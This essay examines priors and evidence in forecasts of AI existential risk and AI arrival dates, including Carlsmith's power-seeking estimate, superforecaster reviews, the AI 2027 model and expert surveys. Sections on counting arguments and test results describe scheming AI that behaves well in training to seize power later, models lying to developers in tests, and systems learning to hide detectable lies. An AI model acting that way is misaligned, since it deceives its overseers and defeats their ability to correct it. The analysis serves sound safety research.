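The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

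### What the six numbers rest on

Only the first premise relies on other people's figures. Carlsmith cites a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 at more than 65%, though such models have priors of their own. He also cites the public forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2038. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2017 gave much less consistent answers. Their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. For "full automation of labor" by the same year, it was 3% or 10%.

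For the second premise, Carlsmith argues that planning and an understanding of the world help with many tasks people want done, and that training might produce both even if nobody asks for them. His main observation in 2021 pointed the other way, since most AI systems then didn't plan or didn't understand their situation. He was also wary of his feeling that some tasks obviously need a planner, because a collection of specialised tools might do them instead.

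Carlsmith draws on history when he discusses his fourth premise. He expects *warning shots* (smaller failures that alert people to the problem) but doubts that everyone will respond well. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. He also lists cases that point the other way. Nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and people have largely left human cloning alone. He doesn't calculate a base rate from any of these cases.

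Carlsmith explains the fifth premise in three sentences. He says that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control, but that by that point "things are looking dire". He admits he hasn't thought very much about the sixth. The later premises therefore have less support, although an error of a given proportion has the same effect on the product whichever premise it is in.

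Carlsmith has two further doubts that the table doesn't list. He has a general sense that detailed stories about the future tend to be wrong, and he notes that the people he talks to about AI risk are mostly friends and colleagues who already worry about it. The first doubt is a prior from a loose reference class, and the second is a reason to discount some of his evidence. He tried to include both "hazily" in the six probabilities, so nobody else can separate out their effect. A reader who is less skeptical than Carlsmith of detailed stories about the future can't tell which premise's probability to raise, or by how much.

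Carlsmith's central estimate of the total risk also varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about, a difference of 3.5 bits without any new evidence. The total is about 0.1% with low values for every premise and about 40% with high values.

### From 5% to above 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added notes to the report that put his total above 10%. Going from 5% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of 2.1, or 1.1 bits. The notes include no new premises and no list of evidence. Froolow, a health economist who reused Carlsmith's model later that year, looked for the revised premises and couldn't find any.

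The original numbers narrow down what could have changed. If Carlsmith had become certain of the first premise and left the rest alone, the product would have risen only to 7.9%. Certainty about the first two would have given 9.9%. Faster AI progress therefore can't explain the increase unless he also enlarged his allowance for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He had probably become more pessimistic about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) or about how the world would respond to failures. A critic would answer each of these changes with different evidence.

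### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom the company classed as AI experts, first answered alone in September 2022. They then argued on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Everyone could revise their answers until May 2023.

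| Premise | Carlsmith | Median of the 21 alone | Final median | Final ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 1.23 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 1.13 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 1.45 |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 0.13 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
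| Overall probability stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.2 |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to the 14% from Carlsmith's estimates. The main disagreement is about what happens after that damage. Carlsmith's estimates imply a 38% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%. Evidence that AI systems are hard to align would not address this disagreement, because the superforecasters were already more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment.

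Some of the gap seems to come from different definitions or values rather than different predictions. On the sixth premise, nine of the 21 superforecasters gave at least 95% and eight gave 20% or less, probably because they had different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe, or of how good a future run by AI might be. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a matter of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. If the superforecasters had used his 95%, the product of their medians would have been 0.5%.

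A median doesn't show whether the people behind it started from base rates or from facts about AI. The reasons are easier to see in the separate reviews of the report by twelve people, mostly philosophers and AI researchers. Their total estimates range from 0.00002% to above 77%, a span of 24 bits. Aschenbrenner (0.5%) thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily, with help from other AI systems and control over computing power, as long as AI did not improve explosively or coordinate to deceive people for a long time. Garfinkel (0.4%) distrusted the analogy with human evolution and found it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that don't seek power. Wallace (2%) suspected that nobody will be able to build APS systems without coming to understand their goals. Kokotajlo (65%) expected such systems around 2030 and doubted that suitable warnings would come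 in time. These reasons are mostly theories about mechanisms and include almost no base rates.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions this distant, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower numbers than he did. He also accepted that if higher numbers would have raised his estimate, lower ones have to reduce it. Suppose he had started at 10%, thought there was a 20% chance that the superforecasters would be as worried as he was, and would have gone to 15% in that case. Their lower numbers should then take him to 8.75%, so that the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 10%. That is a weight of about 0.2 bits. Carlsmith had not recorded such a forecast beforehand, so he could only say afterwards that he would have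 thought lower numbers more likely.

He suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations people have noticed. Weights are harder to argue about than facts, and good forecasters may also have their biggest advantage in setting them.

### Counting goals

The third premise shows most clearly how an estimate can rest almost entirely on a prior. An unsafe system can look attractive to deploy if it is *scheming*, which means behaving well in training because it expects this to bring it power later, for some goal of its own. Carlsmith's second report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), says that much of the case for expecting schemers comes from the *counting argument*. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys in the space we draw from, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then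 we will probably get an X. Here the Xs are the goals that would lead a system to scheme. Almost any long-term goal qualifies, because it gives a clever system a reason to behave well for now. A system that performs well without scheming needs a goal much closer to the one its developers wanted.

In odds, the argument looks like this:

odds of a schemer = (number of schemer goals ÷ number of other goals) × (average chance that training picks a given schemer goal ÷ average chance that it picks a given other goal)

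Both counts include only goals that lead to high scores in training. Schemers and honest systems both score well, so a high score has a Bayes factor of 1 between them and leaves the prior odds unchanged. Carlsmith's "strict" version of the argument sets the second ratio to 1, which applies the principle of indifference to goals. If there are 1,000 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of a schemer. But if training is 10,000 times as likely to pick a given non-schemer goal as a given schemer goal, the odds are 1 to 10. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version without counts, which holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

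Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10 to the power 430 million ways to assign a sum to every pair. Nearly all the assignments that get those 992 problems right give nonsense for the rest, so counting wrongly implies that the network will memorise its examples and fail on new ones.

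Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others. Ordinary training started among the same bad solutions and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples. So training strongly favours some solutions over others, and the second ratio in the formula can be far from 1.

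Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. This doesn't follow from the adding example, because showing that someone had no good reason for a high prior doesn't justify a very low one. Going from 10% to 0.1% takes 6.8 bits of evidence, and for that they rely on some brief points about what training favours. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle sign that it could escape. They left the fuller case to a later essay.

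Carlsmith answered with an example about restaurants. Bob lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and he ate out on Saturday. With no other information, it seems sensible to give Chinese food a high probability. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to the wrong guess about golf, but that is little evidence about where he eats. Carlsmith granted that evidence of Bob's taste in food would matter more. Similarly, if training demonstrably disfavours schemers, that could quickly outweigh any prior from counting, and he would be happy to give counting arguments less attention.

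Another reply, from a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, is that they counted the wrong things. A network consists of millions of adjustable numbers, and simple functions correspond to far more settings of those numbers than complicated functions do. Counting settings instead of functions correctly predicts that the network will learn addition. The commenter thinks that the same count still favours schemers, because "pursue some goal or other" is a shorter specification than "be helpful". A second commenter asked what the counting adds once every possibility has a weight. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible guesses about a coin's bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

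The second commenter has the stronger argument. Once both sides accept that possible goals should be weighted, they disagree about which goals real training favours, and counting the possible goals can't settle that. The strict counting argument is therefore a poor basis for a prior. The hazy one can still support a modest probability of scheming, since nobody has measured the weights for systems capable of it, but it doesn't provide a specific figure.

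### How test results would enter

Carlsmith chose his 40% for the third premise in 2021. By 2026, researchers had published many tests in which AI models deceived people or broke rules to reach a goal. Suppose two people accept the 40% and then read that a model lied to its developers in a test. Both think such a result is 90% likely if the premise is true. The first person thinks it is 30% likely if the premise is false, so the Bayes factor is 3 and the premise's probability rises to 67%. The second thinks it is 80% likely even if the premise is false, because testers who try thousands of scenarios would probably catch a lie. That makes the Bayes factor about 1.1, and the premise's probability rises to 43%. With the other premises unchanged, the first person's total rises from 5.1% to 8.6% and the second's to 5.5%.

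The other premises should change too, though, because a public failure also warns developers. If it convinces the first person that developers will take more care, and they lower the fourth premise from 65% to 50%, the total is 6.6%. Carlsmith gives reasons not to lower that premise too far. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what their developers will notice, so warnings may become rarer even if nobody has solved the underlying problem.

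This makes clean results hard to interpret. If a schemer would pass a test 95% of the time and an honest system 98% of the time, a pass has a Bayes factor of 0.97 and is very weak evidence of honesty. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, complains that they present no theory that data could refute. The complaint would be fair against anyone who counted both lies and clean results as signs of danger, because probability theory doesn't allow that. The first person above, who thinks that one lie triples the odds, has to accept that a clean result would have divided them by seven and lowered the probability of the premise from 40% to 9%. Someone can consistently treat lies as strong evidence and clean results as weak evidence only if lies are rare in tests of both safe and unsafe systems.

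The same experiment can be used to support opposing conclusions. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin, so its goal fitted the training but was wrong. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed the problem. One of Belrose and Pope's commenters takes this as evidence that training tends towards the simple, intended goal once the examples rule out the obvious mistake. Another replies that the agent was far too limited to scheme, and that a system that could scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so more varied examples would not expose it. The Bayes factor therefore depends on whether small agents resemble the systems in Carlsmith's premises, which this experiment can't establish.

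### Whether a list of steps biases the answer

Several reviewers objected to the method itself. Their main worry was what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which anyone can make a claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. People hesitate to give any step more than about 90%, and six steps at 90% multiply to 53%. Carlsmith accepts a second objection, that the conclusion might come true by a route that skips a step, so he treats his product as a lower bound.

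The subtlest part of the fallacy is failing to take the earlier steps into account when estimating the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a careless world, where each of three failures independently has a 90% probability, or a careful one, where each has a 10% probability. Judged separately, each failure has a 50% probability, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability of all three is 36.5%, because the first failure is evidence that the world is careless. The second failure therefore has a probability of 82% given the first, and the third has a probability of 89% given both.

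Individual answers in the Good Judgment exercise suggest that this does happen. Most of the 21 participants gave a total close to the product of their premise probabilities, but one AI expert gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, although the six probabilities multiply to about 0.007%. This expert seems to have estimated how likely each event is without assuming the earlier ones. Another expert gave 15% overall, with probabilities that multiply to 0.4%. Among the other reviewers, Kokotajlo, who raised the fallacy as a worry, gave 65% overall, although his probabilities multiply to 44%.

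Carlsmith argues in his defence that using fewer steps can also mislead. Someone who estimates a catastrophe in a single step may forget how much has to go wrong first, and some events do require many things to happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is weak support, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A forecaster who commented on the report added that in geopolitics people tend to overestimate dramatic events, and that breaking them into steps usually corrects the estimate downwards. This is some evidence for the method, but it comes from questions about wars and elections rather than AI.

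Soares and Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises are all steps to catastrophe, so every doubt about a step lowers the risk estimate. Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right, and he put the chance of catastrophe above 77%. If survival required six successes at 90% each, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. Lifland compared the problem to a board game, in which players look for positions that make a win likely. For AI, such a position might be one where no developer will release a dangerous system. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of holding back for good, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Lifland thought that listing the steps to catastrophe leads readers to picture one system and forget the other developers. He gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

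The probabilities of doom and safety add up to 100%, so any disagreement between the two lists comes from the person filling them in. Carlsmith included positively worded versions, which gave about 95% for avoiding catastrophe, but he had already settled on his answer. He told Lifland that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. Lifland agreed that this would be harder, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. It would be a better test to give each list to a different group of people who had seen neither.

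The choice of list often reflects a prior about what happens by default. One critic of Carlsmith's report thought the world already seemed to be heading for this catastrophe, and saw the report's 5% estimate as 95% confidence that something would prevent it. Carlsmith did not think it strange to be that confident that a particular disaster won't happen. Their differing assumptions about the default outcome are not among the argument's premises.

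### Averaging very different estimates

Froolow's analysis starts from the same decomposition but treats each step as a range. It uses a survey of 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, and a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for another problem. The method draws a value for each step from the spread of answers, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible risks. The distribution leans heavily towards low values because one very low step makes the product tiny, however high the others are. Most of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, even though the respondents' direct estimates were mostly far higher. Froolow's headline figure, a geometric mean, was about 1.6%.

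The objection is that a geometric mean is the wrong summary for someone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose there is an even chance that the true risk is 40% or 0.1%. Across many such cases, catastrophe would follow about 20% of the time, which is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5%. Half of those cases are very safe, as Froolow emphasises, but the other half account for nearly all of the risk.

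Geometric averaging has a better case as a way to combine the opinions of different people, since it amounts to averaging their log-odds. It is then very sensitive to whoever gives the lowest number. The twelve separate reviews of Carlsmith's report show how much this matters, if ">77%" counts as 77% and "<0.001%" as 0.001%:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve reviewers | 17% | 1.3% |
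| Without the two lowest | 20% | 7.4% |

Either figure for the full group could be reported as "the reviewers' estimate", and the 4-bit gap between them comes only from how the answers are averaged. One of the two reviewers with the lowest estimates gave the sixth premise a probability below 0.1%, possibly because they misunderstood the question, and that answer is enough to drag down a geometric mean.

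Froolow's more useful suggestion is to find out which kind of world we live in, instead of refining the average. The experts and non-experts in the survey gave similar answers except on one step. Non-experts put the chance that people could stop a misbehaving AI that already had substantial resources at about one in two, and experts put it at about one in four. Roughly the same step separates Carlsmith from the superforecasters, and it is the one his report supports least.

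## Arrival-date models that state their prior

Carlsmith's first premise, like most estimates of AI risk, needs a probability that advanced AI arrives by some date. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) set out to supply only the prior for such a forecast. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a gathering at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Once a year this person hears how much effort researchers have put in, and that AGI still doesn't exist. Davidson asks what probability this person should have given in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

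### Sixty-four failures and a first guess

One answer comes from Laplace's rule for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance is initially equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, that chance is 1/66, and the chance of AGI within the following 16 years is about 20%. Davidson rejects this rule because it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, since using months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

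His solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the *first-trial probability* (ftp). Then:

chance of success in the next year, after n failures = 1 / (n + 1/ftp)

Setting ftp to 1/2 recovers Laplace's rule. To cover several years, multiply the yearly chances of failure and subtract the product from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

chance of success in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1/ftp − 1)

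For 2021–2036, n is 64 and m is 16.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 straight failures | Chance of AGI in 2021 | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Every row uses the same evidence, so the last three answers differ by a factor of six only because their priors differ. The 64 years of failure are weak evidence for choosing between those priors, favouring 1/1000 over 1/100 by a factor of only 1.5, or 0.6 bits. They are strong evidence only against Laplace's rule, favouring 1/100 over it by a factor of about 40. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far was never a strong reason for a low forecast. Anyone whose forecast for 2036 is well below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

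He chose his first-trial probability from several reference classes and calls all the arguments fairly weak. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. An optimist might infer 1/50 from this list, and someone who allows for the failures it omits might infer 1/300. He bases an upper limit of 1/130 on how rarely technologies have transformed work and society. The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 per year, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

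The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Researchers and computing power were both growing quickly, so counting either of them instead of calendar years puts more trials in the period before 2036. Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. He averaged over these versions, with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and reached 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave results between 1% and 18%. He says he set the weights by intuition.

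The trials in Davidson's basic model do not have to be taken literally. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, and a person can have a view about that without believing that research happens in yearly trials. This answers a reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, who objected that the method is useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The first-trial probability is still a guess, but other people can see what it is.

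### What Davidson left out

Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI was to AGI or how fast it was getting there, though he granted that some people consider this the most important evidence available. He meant the result as a prior for others to update. His 2021 percentages are now out of date, because almost everything that has changed people's minds since then is evidence of the kind he excluded.

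Six more years have passed without AGI by Davidson's definition. If the model is updated only on that fact, its probability of AGI per year falls. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance for 2027–2036 is 2.6%. Over the same six years, AI advanced faster than most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, a year that Davidson's model counts as another failed trial.

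### A curve that outweighed its data

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach in *AI 2027*. They wrote a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027, and published a quantitative model to support the date. They later explained on their site that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the timing was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. So the date began as one forecaster's overall judgement, which already combined prior and evidence.

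The simpler version of the model starts from measurements by METR, which tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate (here 80%). The forecast began in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months. It ended when the horizon was long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Lifland set that threshold at ten years of work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks. Each gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

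The 10% came in for the heaviest criticism from a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The doubling times on that curve are 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, and this endless series adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. Here is what that does to Lifland's threshold, at 2,000 working hours a year and before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

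| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Making AI 60 billion times worse at the outset delays the superhuman coder by eight months on the accelerating curve and by 13 years on the other. When a Reddit user made this change in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because arrival came much later in the runs without the accelerating curve.

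The 10% was therefore a very strong prior, yet the original model included no uncertainty about it. The team gave two reasons to expect some acceleration. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, against seven months for 2019–2025, and moving from week-long to year-long tasks might take fewer new skills than moving from an hour to a week. Neither reason favours this curve over the many others that also bend upwards. To show how little the data could help, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 points. They fit about equally well, but by 2030 one predicts an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The Bayes factor between them is close to 1, so the forecast depends on which curve the modeller preferred beforehand.

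The team preferred a second, more elaborate method, which had a less visible problem. In the write-up, the team fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, to find when AI would match the best human. But the simulation used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand instead of the fitted ones, and Jurkovic's were mostly earlier than the fit implied. Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" the dates. Readers of the write-up could easily have mistaken a personal judgement for a calculation from data.

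### The reply, and a year of revisions

The AI Futures Project paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejected most of the criticism and argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes" alone. It also reported that fixing the faults found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median of the time-horizon method, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029, a delay of 27 months with no new evidence about AI.

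New evidence then led forecasters to earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August the AI Futures Project conceded that people disagree strongly about how much the horizon trend should accelerate, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. It added two other ways to estimate a date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put that speed-up at 2x, thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and expected an automated coder when the speed-up reached 20x. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

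All three routes gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The group mostly avoided looking at results while choosing the inputs, but admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

The *AI 2027* scenario has held up better than its model. The group estimated in August that progress was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The credit belongs mainly to the choice of 2027, a judgement made before the modelling was done. A good guess about two years of progress doesn't validate the model's curve, which would have given nearly the same date for an AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks.

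### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The expert panel behind the risk forecasts quoted earlier gives much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. These forecasts are already becoming outdated. The panel's experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR reported one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

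In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such AI would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028. Their main reason is a METR report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

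Davidson's formula can measure how much evidence these forecasts imply. The table starts from a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 years without success. It uses 20% (25% of 80%) as the panel's figure for 2039 and ignores differences between definitions of AGI.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Davidson-style prior | Bayes factor needed | Weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median expert, by the end of 2039 | 20% | 3.4% | 7 | 2.8 |
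| Lifland and colleagues' low figure, by the end of 2027 | 35% | 0.27% | 200 | 7.6 |
| Lifland and colleagues' high figure, by the end of 2027 | 65% | 0.27% | 690 | 9.4 |

Moving the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 changes each weight by only 2.7 bits. In 2021 that choice determined the answer. Reaching the 2027 forecasts today takes several more bits than any first-trial probability in Davidson's range can provide, so the debate is now about how strong the recent evidence is.

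Lifland and colleagues updated on METR's estimate by running their existing model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule through simulation, and it gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. Observing one would therefore raise the odds of a rival model that had given it 40%, relative to theirs, by a factor of at least ten. Filtering can't show this, because it compares only the futures that one model can produce. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusions. Matching on 1.7 alone also ignores the uncertainty in what is only a rough estimate.

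Tadepalli (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to think that people were updating too fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, which hardly anyone there would accept. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a gain of about 1.3 times and an overall acceleration of 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher, and suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the rest.

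Tadepalli also questions which claim the evidence bears on. METR studied the automation of AI research. Many people who forecast later dates doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. METR's report has a Bayes factor of about 1 for that step. Lifland and colleagues' model treats the step as more of the same research, so the report moves both milestones earlier in their forecast. This disagreement is about the model's structure, so a more precise estimate of Anthropic's pace wouldn't resolve it.

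The time horizons are also disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the original scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the scenario's horizons are more than 110 times too long. If horizons double steadily every 4.5 months, a horizon 111 times shorter delays arrival by 31 months, but on the accelerating curve of 2025 the delay is only four months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than forecast between June and October, which would be a more serious problem for either curve. Better measurements may not come soon, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

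### How easily others could correct each model

Davidson published a tool that lets anyone replace his 1/300 with another number and see the new answer within seconds. Testing the number is much harder. If AGI arrived in 2027, after 70 years of failure, that would favour 1/100 over 1/1000 by a factor of only about 4. Because his prior is almost impossible to refute, its main use is as a fixed starting point for people who want to compare their evidence.

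The *AI 2027* team also published their inputs and code, but they stated their most important assumption in one sentence among many other parameters. They assumed that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete would take 10% less time than the last. The critic titotal needed a critique almost as long as the original write-up to show how this assumption affected the forecast. The open code still made the criticism possible. For instance, titotal ran the model's equation for research speed backwards in time and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas co-author Nikola Jurkovic's own estimate of the boost from AI was 3–30%. The next version of the model replaced the fixed 10% with a range.

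The team's later updates are easier to check because they list each change with its reason. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year, citing how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, which was his median estimate at the time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A reader who was less impressed by Opus 4.6 can add those months back and keep the rest of the forecast.

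## Surveys of experts and forecasts by AI models

Priors are harder to separate from evidence in surveys than in arrival-date models, because surveys usually collect only posteriors. The organisers then average the answers, which mixes many unstated priors with many interpretations of the evidence.

Surveys at least put the same question to many people, which makes the answers easier to compare than separate estimates. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists three estimates from AI researchers that are hard to compare because their time frames and conditions differ. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no stated time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation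 or coordinated slowdown.

### How wording moved researchers' answers

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The odds at the mean are 3.7 times the odds at the median, so summarizing the answers by the mean instead of the median raises the estimate by 1.9 bits. Across three wordings of the extinction question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

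The survey's design allows the effect of question wording to be measured. For questions about dates, a random half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until they would consider it 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have had similar priors and evidence. Yet the first group gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 34 years, while the second gave the same chance within 17 years.

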